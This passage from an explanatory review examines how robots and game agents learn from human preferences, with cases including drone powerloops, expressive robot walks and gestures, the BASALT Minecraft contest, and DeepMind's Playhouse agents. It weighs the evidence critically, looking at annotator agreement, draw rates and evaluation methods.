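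REC reached 88.4 percent of the reference and Preference PPO 55.2 percent, but with only three runs and such large standard deviations, the exact percentages mean little. The researchers credit the new formula and the bonus with the largest gains, although on the drone the bonus lowered the average until they added resetting. Because the shaped reward both generated the comparisons and scored the result, the 88.4 percent measures how much of a known reward is preserved when it is turned into comparisons, not how well REC captures human taste.

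In a separate experiment, a person judged 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips and answered "I can't tell" on 64, which left 1,000 usable answers. Training and judging together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The annotator also chose which saved version of the policy to fly. That version performed continuous powerloops on the real drone without further training, as did the policies trained on the shaped reward and on synthetic comparisons. The researchers then used human comparisons alone to teach a vertical figure of eight, for which they had written no reward, and flew that too.

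### What does 60.7 percent agreement mean?

The researchers also checked how often the annotator chose the clip with the higher shaped reward.

| | Annotator chose the first clip | Annotator chose the second clip | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clip scored higher | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Second clip scored higher | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Leaving out ties, the annotator and the shaped reward agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7 percent, compared with about half expected by chance. The researchers conclude that hand-written rewards miss what observers value, such as smoothness, timing and visual impression. They add that the annotator had designed the shaped reward, so inexperience with the task cannot explain the gap. However, the annotator could still have become tired or careless over a thousand similar clips.

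The other explanation is that the annotator was noisy. Suppose the shaped reward captured the annotator's taste perfectly and some answers were random. Random answers would agree with the reward half the time, so about 79 percent of all answers would have to be random to bring agreement down to 60.7 percent. It seems unlikely that a policy learned to fly loops from such answers. Now suppose the annotator mistakenly picked the clip they liked less in one answer out of five. If these mistakes were unrelated to the reward, the reward would match the annotator's real preference on about 68 percent of pairs. So a fairly high error rate would explain some of the disagreement but leave most of it unexplained.

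The table contains a hint of noise. The annotator chose the higher-scoring clip 66 percent of the time when it came first, but 55 percent when it came second. Overall, the annotator chose the first clip in 519 of the 924 pairs, which is more than chance would explain if the order was random. This could come from a habit of favouring one side of the screen, or from the way the software made pairs, since it matched some new clips with older ones and may have put the newer clip first.

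The pairs were also harder than average. The software picked some of them because the five networks disagreed about the winner (a third of all pairs according to the paper's main text, half according to its appendix). The shaped reward never produces a tie, so it ranks one clip higher even when the two are almost identical. Agreement would probably be higher on a random sample with more obvious failures.

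Some of the disagreement may even count in the reward's favour, because the annotator could not see rates of rotation or energy use. The researchers also acknowledge that the verdict depends on the viewpoint. The shaped reward gives its largest weight to drift out of the plane of the loop, which is hard to see from a camera facing the loop because the movement is towards or away from the viewer.

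The shaped reward was probably a poor guide to this annotator's judgement, but the figure is weak evidence about hand-written rewards in general because it comes from one reward, one manoeuvre and one person. An earlier version of *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, by Merk, Geles and colleagues, referred to "human raters" in the plural, which makes the evidence sound broader. Showing the annotator some pairs twice would have measured the noise directly, and the researchers leave agreement between independent annotators to future work. A more useful test for style would be to have outside viewers compare flights by a policy trained on the shaped reward with flights by one trained on human answers. Both policies flew the loop, so the drone's ability to fly it does not show that comparisons made it look better.

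### Happy walks and polite gestures

A formula can describe the shape of a powerloop, but people may disagree about what a happy walk looks like. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) train a single policy instead of a new one for each mood. The policy takes five numbers as settings: a speed, a body tilt and one number for each of three gaits. The user types a description such as "playful", and a language model proposes four combinations of settings. The user watches the four resulting walks and ranks them, which yields six pairwise comparisons. The software assumes that each comparison also holds for shorter pieces of the walks, then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the settings the user wants.

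In one study, 11 people watched videos of walks meant to express five moods, and preferred this method's walks to the alternatives about 76 percent of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how well the walk matched the mood, the method scored 5.46, compared with 4.44 for learning from rankings of random walks and 4.33 for letting the language model choose the settings alone. In a second study, five people each described two moods of their own and ranked the candidate walks. They preferred the method's result about 77 percent of the time. Typing further instructions to the language model helped little, and the resulting walks scored 4.2, compared with 5.5 for the method. The researchers also ran their policies on Pupper, a small four-legged robot.

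The samples are small, but the judges here were not the researchers, and they compared competing methods. This is better evidence about style than a video of a successful backflip. However, the problem is also easier. Four rankings are enough only because the search covers five numbers, and no ranking could produce a movement that the policy had not already learned.

Training the gait itself on preferences remains uncommon for legged robots, which *MAPL* (2026) attributes to walking involving several objectives at once. Two walks from the same policy often look alike, so *DAPPER* (2025) trains several policies for a four-legged robot and shows people pairs drawn from across them, favouring pairs that a person can tell apart. PEBBLE instead asks mostly about pairs that its reward model rates as nearly even. Those answers would be the most informative from a perfect judge, but a person may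 not see any difference.

*ExpressMM* (2026) describes an earlier study in which robot arms learned style from people's preferences between candidate movements. Participants rated happy, sad and hesitant versions of carrying, placing and handing over an object as more expressive than movements without the learned style.

The study with the most judges was on gestures. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) had a language model write code that made Pepper, a humanoid robot, gesture along with 50 spoken phrases. Over five rounds, 250 people watched videos and rated the gestures from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, giving 1,000 ratings per round. The researchers converted the ratings into preference pairs and trained the language model on them with direct preference optimization. They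 also added a summary of viewers' comments to its prompt.

Every measure improved significantly between the first round and the last, but the gains were modest. The relevance of encouraging gestures rose from 2.00 to 2.78, while the largest gain in expressiveness, for apologies, was only 0.32. Much of the improvement came from the comments in the prompt. When the researchers removed them from the final system, the language model used the same four or five gestures for everything. Each rating was for a single gesture, so variety did not directly raise the scores.

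### Robots behind the camera

Filming is the closest match to taking the scenic picture in MakeWaterfall. *Can a Robot Become a Movie Director?* (2019) presents a drone that learns to choose its camera angles. According to the survey *Camera Trajectory Generation* (2025), the drone's creators trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, using both hand-written rewards and rewards from people, and tested it in the real world.

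Other camera robots learn from existing models that score how attractive a photo is. *AutoPhoto* (AlZayer, Lin and Bala, 2021) used such a model as the reward to train an agent to move around simulated indoor scenes and take a well-composed photo. The system also worked on a real ground robot. *Robotic Photography System based on Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) first trains a robot arm on 600 demonstrations covering 42 instructions, such as what to photograph and from where. The arm then takes several photographs, and an aesthetic model scores them to provide preferences for further training. One of the final measures of success also comes from an aesthetic model, so a high result on that measure doesn't show whether people like the photographs better.

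A system can also use comparisons to choose shots without training a policy. The system in *Agentic Aerial Cinematography* (2025) compares rendered views of a scene before the drone takes off and uses each result to choose the next camera position to try. An ordinary motion planner then flies the drone through the chosen positions. This separates the fuzzy goal of a good view from safe flight, which engineers already know how to specify.

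### Movements that fit inside a clip

These tasks suit comparisons because a judge can see the quality that matters within a second or two, or in a single photograph. Strides, flips and loops also repeat, so almost any clip shows some of the movement being judged. The judge does not have to remember what happened a minute earlier or guess what will happen next.

The agent trained with human feedback never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. A viewer also has to watch several videos of Pepper to notice that its gestures are monotonous. Clark and colleagues say their method does not yet handle sequences of behaviours. A robot that greets someone happily and then backs away nervously would need two good walks and a convincing change from one to the other.

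## Have comparisons worked for open-ended tasks such as building a beautiful waterfall?

In BASALT, the Minecraft contest that includes MakeWaterfall, no team known to have tried training on comparisons visibly benefited from it. The contest ran at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021 and 2022, and both times the highest-ranked agents relied on hand-written scripts, imitation of human players or both. However, the organisers describe only three teams that tried comparisons. One had no human answers to train on, and the other two had little computing power and started from agents that could barely attempt the tasks. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence against the method.

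### Four tasks without a reward

BASALT has three tasks besides MakeWaterfall. In FindCave, the agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to find a natural cave, without digging down to one. In CreateVillageAnimalPen, it has five minutes to fence off a pen next to a village house and lure two animals of the same kind inside. In BuildVillageHouse, it has twelve minutes to add a house in the style of the village, without damaging anything, and then show it from all sides. In all four tasks, the agent sees only the screen image and acts only through the keys and mouse, and the game gives no reward. Teams received a short written description of each task and recordings of people doing it.

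The organisers chose Minecraft partly because agents in simpler test beds can make progress towards the goal without being told what it is. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) point out in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* that an agent that ignores the aim of an Atari game often gets stuck or dies, so agents driven purely by curiosity tend to score well without any reward. They also cite an experiment on Hopper, a one-legged robot, in which a reward that was the same at every step produced about a third of an expert's score, because surviving goes along with doing well. In Minecraft, an agent can wander around the mountains for five minutes without anything going wrong, so it has to learn from people that they want a waterfall.

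TrueSkill rated the agents separately on each task, and the organisers then put the ratings on a common scale:

score = (agent's rating − average rating) / max(spread, 1)

The average and the spread (a standard deviation) are taken over all entries for that task, so an average entry scores 0. If every agent behaves alike, the spread is tiny, and the minimum of 1 stops trivial differences from looking large. An agent's overall score is its average over the four tasks. Shah and colleagues warn that these scores are meaningful only within the group of agents being compared. A score of 1 in 2022 could therefore be better or worse than a score of 1 in 2021.

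The main restriction was that teams could not take extra information from inside the game. To check for cheating, the organisers retrained the leading entries from the teams' code. They allowed up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback for all four tasks combined.

### 2021: a reward model that predicted well and didn't help

A team called KAIROS won in 2021 with an average of 0.67. Its agent was a state machine, a program that moves through a fixed set of stages and behaves differently in each. One network, trained on about 82,000 human-labelled images, classified what the agent was looking at (a cave, a mountain, water and so on). Another network, trained on the recordings to move like human players, walked the agent to a good spot. The team scripted most of the rest by hand.

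KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall, and the next best team scored 0.21. KAIROS was close to average on the other three tasks, so its overall win came from the waterfall. The 2021 ranking included no human players, which makes 2.81 hard to interpret. The agent may have built beautiful waterfalls, or it may just have usually built one when its rivals usually didn't. The overall result was close. The second and third teams averaged 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues think another round of judging could plausibly have reordered the top three.

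The second-place team, obsidian, used imitation alone but gave its policy a memory of earlier steps. This memory let the agent learn to stay near its waterfall and end the attempt there instead of walking away, which often determined whether the attempt succeeded.

NotYourRL, in third place, trained a reward model on comparisons of clips, much as Christiano and colleagues had done. But the team was short of time, so it generated the answers automatically, using three rules:

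- A clip of a human player beats any clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of a policy acting at random.
- A clip from later in an episode beats a clip from earlier, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end.

The reward model predicted these answers with over 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, but training an agent on its scores brought no visible improvement. The team submitted an agent trained only by imitation.

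It would be easy to read this as a failure of learning from human preferences, but no human preferences were involved. A network could probably get most of these answers right without knowing anything about waterfalls. To apply the first rule, it only has to recognise that a person is at the controls, which may be obvious from how smoothly the view turns. The third rule is simply wrong for an agent that never gets anywhere, since its last minute of wandering is no better than its first. Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but conveyed too little about the task, and that real human feedback would most likely have helped more. That seems plausible, though the team did not test it. (Even with human answers, high accuracy on recorded clips would not guarantee good behaviour, because training takes the agent into situations that the recordings don't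 cover.)

### 2022: scripts beat comparisons

The 2022 teams started with a much more capable agent. OpenAI provided VPT (Video PreTraining), a network that had learned to play Minecraft from recordings and could already walk around and explore. The organisers' baseline was VPT trained further to imitate the recordings for each task. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the entries and reports their scores. The table shows some of these scores, along with those of two expert human players and an agent that acted at random.

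| Player | Method | Waterfall | House | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | | 2.42 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | Scripts and detectors | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from similar recorded situations | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | Imitation with hand-written rules | 0.43 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | Imitation | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
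| KAIROS | Imitation and comparisons | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and comparisons, still in development | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | | −1.29 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp, the winning team, noticed that in all four tasks the agent has to walk around, find a target and then do the job there. The team used VPT for the walking. To find the targets, it trained detectors for caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops on about 26,000 images it had labelled by hand. It used scripts for most of the rest. To build the house, the agent found flat ground and then ran fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors.

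The team voggite had the second-best agent on the waterfall task. The team gave rare actions more weight in training so that imitation would not miss the brief moment when a player pours the water. It also wrote a rule that made the agent start climbing down for the picture once it had emptied the bucket.

KAIROS returned with several of the same people and a completely different approach, this time following the spirit of the contest. While the agent practised, people compared videos of its attempts, and the team fitted a reward model to their answers with the Bradley–Terry formula. The team then trained the policy both to imitate the recordings and to raise the learned reward, with penalties for straying from the recordings or changing too much from one round to the next.

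KABasalt similarly aimed to combine imitation with a reward model based on comparisons, starting with imitation. Its main contribution was getting VPT to work with existing reinforcement learning software, and the team was still developing its solution when the organisers wrote their report. It is unclear how much its agent had learned from comparisons by the time the judges saw it. Both teams won research prizes because the contest's advisers valued ambitious ideas even when scores were low.

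Both entries finished just below the baseline, but the differences of 0.04 and 0.06 are too small to show that comparisons did harm. On some tasks the entries did as well as the baseline or better. KAIROS beat it on caves and houses, and KABasalt matched it on waterfalls and beat it on houses. The ranking also lacks the most useful control, the same KAIROS agent trained without comparisons. The baseline is a poor substitute because its imitation algorithm was also different from the one KAIROS used.

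### Was this a fair test?

I would not put much weight on these results as a test of RLHF, mainly because there were only ten hours of feedback for four tasks, or two and a half hours per task. In that time, Christiano and colleagues' contractors could have compared about 2,500 pairs of short clips, which was more than enough to teach Hopper a backflip. But MakeWaterfall needs longer videos, and BASALT's judges took about five minutes to compare two whole attempts. At that pace, there would be time for about 30 comparisons per task, and roughly nine would be draws if judges called them as often as they did for the waterfalls in 2022.

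Computing time was just as limited, with four days for four tasks, or one day each, on a single graphics card that was already old. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that VPT's developers used about 230,000 hours of play when they trained it further by reinforcement learning. To fit that into a day, the game would have to run nearly 10,000 times faster than real time. MakeWaterfall is a shorter task, and not every agent needs so much practice, but reinforcement learning in Minecraft is slow even when the game provides a reward.

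The agents were also too weak to learn much about beauty from the comparisons. Thirty answers about which of two agents wanders more sensibly might improve how an agent walks, but they contain no information about where a waterfall looks best.

Teams also had no quick way to tell whether a change had helped. With a written reward, a programmer can run the changed agent overnight and check its score in the morning. Here, someone had to watch the videos. The public leaderboard in 2021 was meant to provide this feedback, but it had too few comparisons, and Shah and colleagues report that the final ranking was completely different. The lack of quick feedback affected every team and was probably worst for those using comparisons, because a disappointing agent could result from a problem with the reward model, the reinforcement learning or the connection to VPT.

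On the other hand, everyone faced the same limits, and scripts did well within them. The BASALT results suggest that when human time is short, labelling images and writing rules is a good way to get a working Minecraft agent. But the ten-hour limit applied to feedback during retraining, and GoUp had apparently labelled its images beforehand. So the winning agent also learned a good deal from people, but they taught it by marking objects in pictures, which is much easier than judging a whole attempt.

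### What judges noticed about GoUp's waterfalls

The judgements from 2022 are useful, though they show little about training. Milani and colleagues published them in BEDD, the dataset of BASALT recordings and evaluations. BEDD contains 3,049 comparisons between 17 players, made by 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The players are 13 teams' agents, the baseline, the random agent and two human experts, who also co-wrote the paper.

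To serve as judges, workers needed a strong record on the platform and had to pass a short test on Minecraft. The organisers also read the judges' written justifications and threw out 417 answers, about 12 percent, for problems such as duplicated or irrelevant text. No single worker gave more than about a tenth of the answers.

The organisers spent $14,849 on all this, or nearly five dollars per usable comparison. At that rate, a team that wanted thousands of careful judgements of whole waterfalls would need tens of thousands of dollars. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that their short-clip comparisons cost less than a cent each.

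GoUp did worse on the judges' questions about particular qualities than its overall score suggests. It created waterfalls at nearly the human rate but did badly on location and picture, and it did poorly on the judges' other questions too.

Yet GoUp scored 1.21 on the waterfall overall, far above any other agent. This makes sense if most of its rivals built no waterfall, since a judge will rightly prefer a video with an ugly waterfall to one with none. The overall ranking therefore mostly measured whether agents did the task at all. Beauty would start to matter only once both players regularly built waterfalls. In 2022, that was reliably true only when the two humans played each other.

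A reward model trained on these overall verdicts would likewise mostly learn that a waterfall is better than no waterfall, and a program could have checked whether there was one. To learn about location or framing, the model would need either the answers to the separate questions or comparisons between two finished waterfalls.

The tone of the judges' written justifications was a poor guide to quality. Software classed 65 percent of comments as positive when the comparison involved the baseline, and 63 percent when it involved the random agent. Milani and colleagues suggest that judges may have been kind because they knew the players were in a competition. A developer who used the tone of the comments as a reward would have learned almost nothing about which of these two agents was better.

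### Why there were fewer draws in 2022

In 2021, judges called 80 percent of comparisons a draw. In 2022, according to Milani and colleagues, the figure was 28 percent for caves, 31 percent for waterfalls, and 44 percent each for pens and houses. Draws matter for training as well as for ranking, because at the 2021 rate judges expressed a preference in only one comparison out of five.

Part of the explanation may be that the agents had improved. With VPT, they could all move around the world, and they differed more clearly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. Consistent with this, draws were most common on the pen and house tasks, where hardly any agent made much progress.

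The judges had changed too. The 2021 contest used a small pool of contractors, while the 2022 contest used screened online workers who had to explain every verdict. Fewer draws do not necessarily mean better judgements, because having to write an explanation might make people look harder for a difference, but it might also make them invent one. It is easier to write "the left player explored more" than to explain why two players who wandered aimlessly were equally bad.

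Another possible reason is that the 2022 pool included two human experts, who were easy to tell apart from the agents. If the organisers paired players evenly, about 23 percent of comparisons involved at least one human. If none of those ended in a draw, the draw rate for the remaining comparisons would be between 36 and 57 percent, depending on the task. That is higher than the published figures but well below 80 percent, so the human players can account for only part of the drop.

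The organisers changed the agents, the judges and the form at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Showing some of the 2021 videos to the 2022 judges would have helped separate these effects.

### Mirror: learning from video alone

A newer system, Mirror, does better on the waterfall task without using comparisons. Ryu and colleagues at MIT wanted an agent that could learn from videos of people playing, without a reward or a record of which keys the players pressed.

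Mirror has two parts. The first is a video generator, which the researchers trained on about 2,900 hours of Minecraft footage and then on the BASALT recordings for each task. It takes what the agent has seen so far and generates the next second or two of video, showing what a human player might do. The second part is a smaller network that infers which keys and mouse movements would produce what the video shows.

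At first, the smaller network has not learned what the controls do. The generated video might show the player walking forward while the agent spins on the spot. But the agent records what happened and which keys it pressed, so even a failed attempt is a correct example of what those keys do. The network trains on these examples, and the generator makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up. Random variation in the actions helps when the agent is stuck. For instance, if it has never poured water, the generator keeps generating videos of pouring until the agent happens to press the right button.

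The researchers tested Mirror after five hours of play, using the 11 test worlds from 2022. They also trained a version whose smaller network learned from recorded key presses. They scored the BEDD videos of GoUp and the human players.

| Task | Mirror | Mirror with recorded key presses | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 91% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 45% | 36% | 100% |
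| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

KAIROS, UniTeam and a policy trained by behavioural cloning all scored 0 percent on the waterfall task. Ryu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, Mirror is the first method to succeed on it with learned behaviour alone. They did not include voggite, the runner-up on waterfalls in 2022, in the comparison, but their claim would not cover it because it uses hand-written rules.

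With 11 worlds, 36 percent means four successes and 45 percent means five, so the recorded key presses made a difference in only one world. Four successes out of 11 are compatible with a true success rate from about 11 to 69 percent. Mirror also used far more computing power than the contest allowed. Training its video generator on general Minecraft footage took about 4,700 hours on modern graphics cards, while BASALT entries got four days on one old card. Mirror's lead over the 2022 entries therefore doesn't show that learning from video is better than learning from comparisons.

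### A waterfall in view and a good waterfall

Mirror's scores don't measure beauty. Its task description specifies a "beautiful" waterfall and a "nice" view, but an attempt succeeds if the agent places the water and the waterfall is in view in the final frame. Running out of time while facing the waterfall counts as taking the picture. A trickle down a dirt bank therefore scores the same as a cascade off a cliff. The researchers describe Mirror's waterfalls as diverse and similar to human ones, and they may well be, since the video generator learned from human players, but no independent judges compared them. The BEDD guidelines require human judges for the final evaluation, so Mirror can't yet be placed in the BASALT ranking.

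GoUp's success rate depended heavily on how success was checked. The judges in 2022 found that its agent created waterfalls nearly as often as people did. Under the stricter rule of Ryu and colleagues, it succeeded in only four of 11 worlds, probably because it often poured the water but didn't end up looking at it. Ryu and colleagues describe the agent placing the water and then freezing once it was underwater. Both results can be right, but neither measures how the waterfall looked.

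The house task shows the gap between checkable success and judged quality even more clearly. According to Ryu and colleagues, GoUp's scripts built a successful house in 10 of 11 worlds, almost matching the human players' success rate. The judges in 2022 gave those houses a score of 1.11, compared with 2.28 and 2.34 for the human ones. That is only a little more than halfway from the typical agent's score to a human's. Ryu and colleagues define success for caves and waterfalls but not for houses, so it's hard to know how demanding their check was. The judges had been asked to look for a house that matched the village and didn't damage it. A fixed sequence of actions can put up walls and a door, but it builds much the same house in a desert village as in a snowy one unless someone writes a script for each style.

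The gap shows that human judges can still see large differences after the work has passed a program's check for completion. An agent would have to learn those differences from comparisons, and the gap does not prove that this would have produced better houses.

Mirror might be a better starting point for that than anything available in 2022. If it builds a waterfall and keeps it in view in about 36 percent of attempts, roughly one random pair of attempts in eight would contain two finished waterfalls. A program could find those pairs and send only them to the judges, who could then compare the location and the picture instead of spending five minutes comparing two agents that got lost.

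## Does human feedback improve a robot or agent that can already act?

A starting point like Mirror matters because comparisons can only rank what an agent already does. If an agent completes a task in 5 percent of its attempts, only one in 400 random pairs of attempts gives a judge two successes to compare. At 70 percent, about half do.

Hopper learned its backflip without such a head start. A slightly higher hop is visibly closer to a flip, so even the first human comparisons were informative. There are no similar intermediate steps between wandering around the mountains and emptying a bucket of water in the right place.

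Researchers who train real robots on fuzzy goals now often begin with a policy that can do the task. In *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026), the robot starts with a policy for peeling real fruit and vegetables, then gets preference-based training meant to improve the peels. The main measure is a human score for the thickness, length and continuity of the peel. *CLIFT* (2026) starts with a humanoid robot that has learned from demonstrations. One expert compared 100 pairs of attempts, looking for cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contacts as well as success. These comparisons were too few to train a large reward model from scratch, so the researchers used them to choose among rewards generated by a vision-language model.

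### Marking moments instead of comparing clips

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team reported the main early success with this approach in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The agent acts in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of toys and household objects, where a person called the setter gives it instructions or asks it questions. The team first recorded pairs of people, one as the setter and the other carrying out the requests, and used behavioural cloning to train the agent to copy the second person. People then played as setters with the cloned agent in five-minute sessions.

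Raters watched recordings of these sessions from the agent's viewpoint and marked moments of progress and regress. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck or entering the bedroom counted as progress, while picking up something else or knocking over other objects counted as regress. The raters made about 14 marks per session, or 5.1 million over 364,690 sessions.

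The team did not ask raters to compare two sessions, because the rooms, conversations and tasks differed too much. Starting both sessions from the same state would help, but long sessions diverge anyway, and resetting a real robot's surroundings is tedious.

Instead, the team treated each mark as a comparison between two moments in the same session. A network assigns a utility, U, to everything that has happened up to a given moment. For an earlier and a later moment,

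P(later preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(earlier) − U(later)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula rearranged, and the team calls the method inter-temporal Bradley–Terry modelling. The later of the two moments counts as preferred if there are only progress marks between them, and the earlier one does if there are only regress marks. The software ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them. If there are no marks, training moves the two utilities closer together.

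The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, U(next) − U(now), so the rewards over a session add up to the final utility minus the initial one. This largely avoids the problem that equal-length clips leave a constant undetermined. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the rewards, and the agent earns roughly nothing during stretches without marks, so it gains little by stalling.

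For a fuzzy goal, though, these marks don't show which of two results is better, as comparisons do. A rater can mark the moment when an agent places the last block of a tower without ever judging whether that tower looks better than another. Every mark also counts equally. With waterfalls, a rater would probably mark pouring the water as progress in both a good attempt and a mediocre one, so the network would learn little about the difference.

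### What the marks added to imitation

Reinforcement learning needs more practice than the agent could get with live people, so the team recreated the starting state of recorded sessions and replayed the setter's side while the agent acted freely. This let the agent practise following instructions, but a replayed setter could not answer its questions. During reinforcement learning, the team kept training the agent on the recordings of human players, which also helped keep its behaviour human-like.

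In new live sessions, the resulting agent succeeded 89 percent of the time, about 93 percent of the human rate in the same role. It did significantly better than the agent trained by imitation alone and finished sooner. The team also collected 162 difficult situations from earlier sessions, had each agent attempt each situation ten times, and asked people which attempts succeeded. The agent trained with feedback again did better than the imitation agents, including one with more than twice as many parameters.

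On an automatic test of putting one object next to another, further imitation training had stopped helping, but adding reinforcement learning on the learned reward roughly doubled the agent's success rate. The agents with and without reinforcement learning had nearly the same network and differed mainly in whether they trained on human feedback, a control that BASALT's preference-based entries lacked.

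The team trained another agent with a hand-written reward instead of human feedback, using the exact success conditions of six automatic tests. This agent did well on those tests but poorly when people judged it on the 162 situations, probably because people's requests are much more varied than the tests.

The marked recordings cover about 30,000 hours of play, compared with BASALT's ten hours of live feedback. A smaller experiment, which also needed a lot of feedback, suggests that repeated rounds help. The team collected 55,000 sessions in which people asked for a tower, trained an agent on the marks, and then collected another 66,000 sessions with the improved agent. Both rounds of training helped, and the second agent scored higher than people on the team's tower test.

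The goal was partly fuzzy. A program can check whether a cup is on a table, but not whether an agent has done what someone meant by "near you" in every possible room. But the judges reported only success or failure, so the results provide little evidence about beauty or style. People made new judgements of the final agent, which are stronger evidence of improvement than a rise in the learned reward.

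The team also warns that its method may produce short-sighted agents. Raters find immediate progress easier to spot, and may mark a necessary step in a longer plan as regress. The training settings may make this worse, since a reward 100 steps away counted for less than 2 percent as much as an immediate one. The gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving and handling objects.

### Asking what was better about an attempt

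A judge may struggle to say which of two robot attempts at serving toast is better overall if one uses the spatula but drops the toast and the other delivers it safely but touches it with the gripper. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask annotators to watch two whole attempts and, for each of several qualities such as speed, hygiene and plating, pick the better one or rate them equal.

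In the toast task, annotators named the qualities themselves. They compared 295 pairs and used 41 labels, many of them synonyms. The researchers fixed the list of qualities in advance for the other three real-robot tasks, which were setting a table, folding shorts and placing a cube in a chosen bowl.

The reward model is a vision-language model that scores the video in response to a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit these scores to the answers on each quality. The model takes earlier images into account, so its score for a moment can depend on what the robot did before.

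The next step uses a form of imitation instead of trial-and-error reinforcement learning. The software scores every recorded attempt on every quality, adds those scores to the robot's text instruction, and trains the policy to reproduce the attempt given that instruction. A fast attempt with poor hygiene teaches the policy what fast, unhygienic behaviour looks like. When the robot runs, the operator asks for high scores on all the desired qualities. The researchers can then collect new attempts and comparisons and repeat the process. They started from π0.5, a robot policy with broad prior training.

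The table shows success rates on the real robot, with 20 attempts per method on each task.

| Training | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation with successful robot attempts added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall comparisons | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Separate qualities | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

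The new method beat imitation by 44 percentage points and overall comparisons by 41. The researchers tried to collect as many answers for the overall comparisons as for the new method, which required many more pairs of videos. They did not manage this for the shorts because it would have cost too much. Both methods trained the policy the same way, so the main difference was the kind of question the annotators answered.

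The cube task inflates the advantage of separate qualities, because it tests whether an operator can choose a bowl by asking for a high score on that bowl. An overall score gives no way to choose a bowl, so the other methods placed the cube almost at random. Without this task, the averages are 73 percent for separate qualities, 39 percent for overall comparisons and 31 percent for imitation. The difference is still large, but most of it comes from the toast. For the shorts, separate qualities had 11 successes and overall comparisons had 6, a difference that could easily be chance.

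On these tasks, comparisons of overall quality improved only slightly on imitation. Comparisons may therefore not help much even when the starting policy is competent, and a judge's single verdict may hide too many trade-offs to be useful.

Success also depends on how the policy uses the scores. In a simulated task of putting two objects into boxes in the right order, the full method succeeded 84 percent of the time. When the researchers averaged the scores and used them only to give better attempts more weight in imitation, success fell to 18 percent. In another simulation, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right. The full method learned to place it quickly on the right.

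As the robot got better at folding, the annotators shifted their attention from whether it made each fold to wrinkles and alignment. Separate questions also make better use of viewing time, and each answer took roughly half as long to collect as an overall comparison.

Some of these goals, such as attractive plating and careful handling, were fuzzy, but others only sounded fuzzy. For example, the researchers defined a formal table setting mainly by which side of the large plate the small plate was on, which a program could check. They also measured the final policies by success rate rather than by asking new judges which robot had done the nicer job. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for evaluating robot policies, describes RoboArena, which would suit that kind of judging because its judges compare two fixed policies without knowing which is which.

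### Taking over the controls

A person who sees a robot about to make a mistake can take over the controls instead of waiting to compare recordings. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each such intervention as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot was about to take in the same situation. Training moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the robot's.

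A separate reward of 1 tells the robot when it has completed the task, as judged by a classifier that looks at camera images. From this reward, the system estimates how much each action is worth in the long run. It then uses the estimates to decide how strongly an intervention should influence the policy:

target weight = 1 / (1 + exp(Q(policy) − Q(human)))

Here Q(policy) is the estimated value of the action the current policy would choose, and Q(human) is the estimated value of the person's action. The weight is 0.5 if the two values are equal and rises if Q(human) is higher. The system also pushes the weight towards zero in situations the robot handled without help, so that it does not apply corrections there.

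In tests on three tasks, a robot arm trained with OHP-RL pressed a bell in 100 percent of attempts, pushed a ball to its destination in 70 percent and moved a sandbag in 68 percent. An imitation method that also learned from interventions succeeded in 64, 26 and 12 percent. Among other methods that combined interventions with reinforcement learning, two also reached 100 percent on the bell, and one reached 66 percent on the sandbag. OHP-RL's clearest advantage was on the ball, where the best alternative reached 46 percent.

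On the bell task, success fell to 34 percent when the researchers removed reinforcement learning on the task reward. Interventions helped the robot learn, but they did not replace a signal that the task was finished.

The robot's initial policy was nearly random, so OHP-RL did not refine a competent one. The robot's early competence came from a few successful demonstrations and the person at the controls. An intervention also provides different information from a viewer's comparison, because it shows what to do next as well as rejecting what the robot was about to do. Like demonstrations, interventions require a person who can operate the robot.

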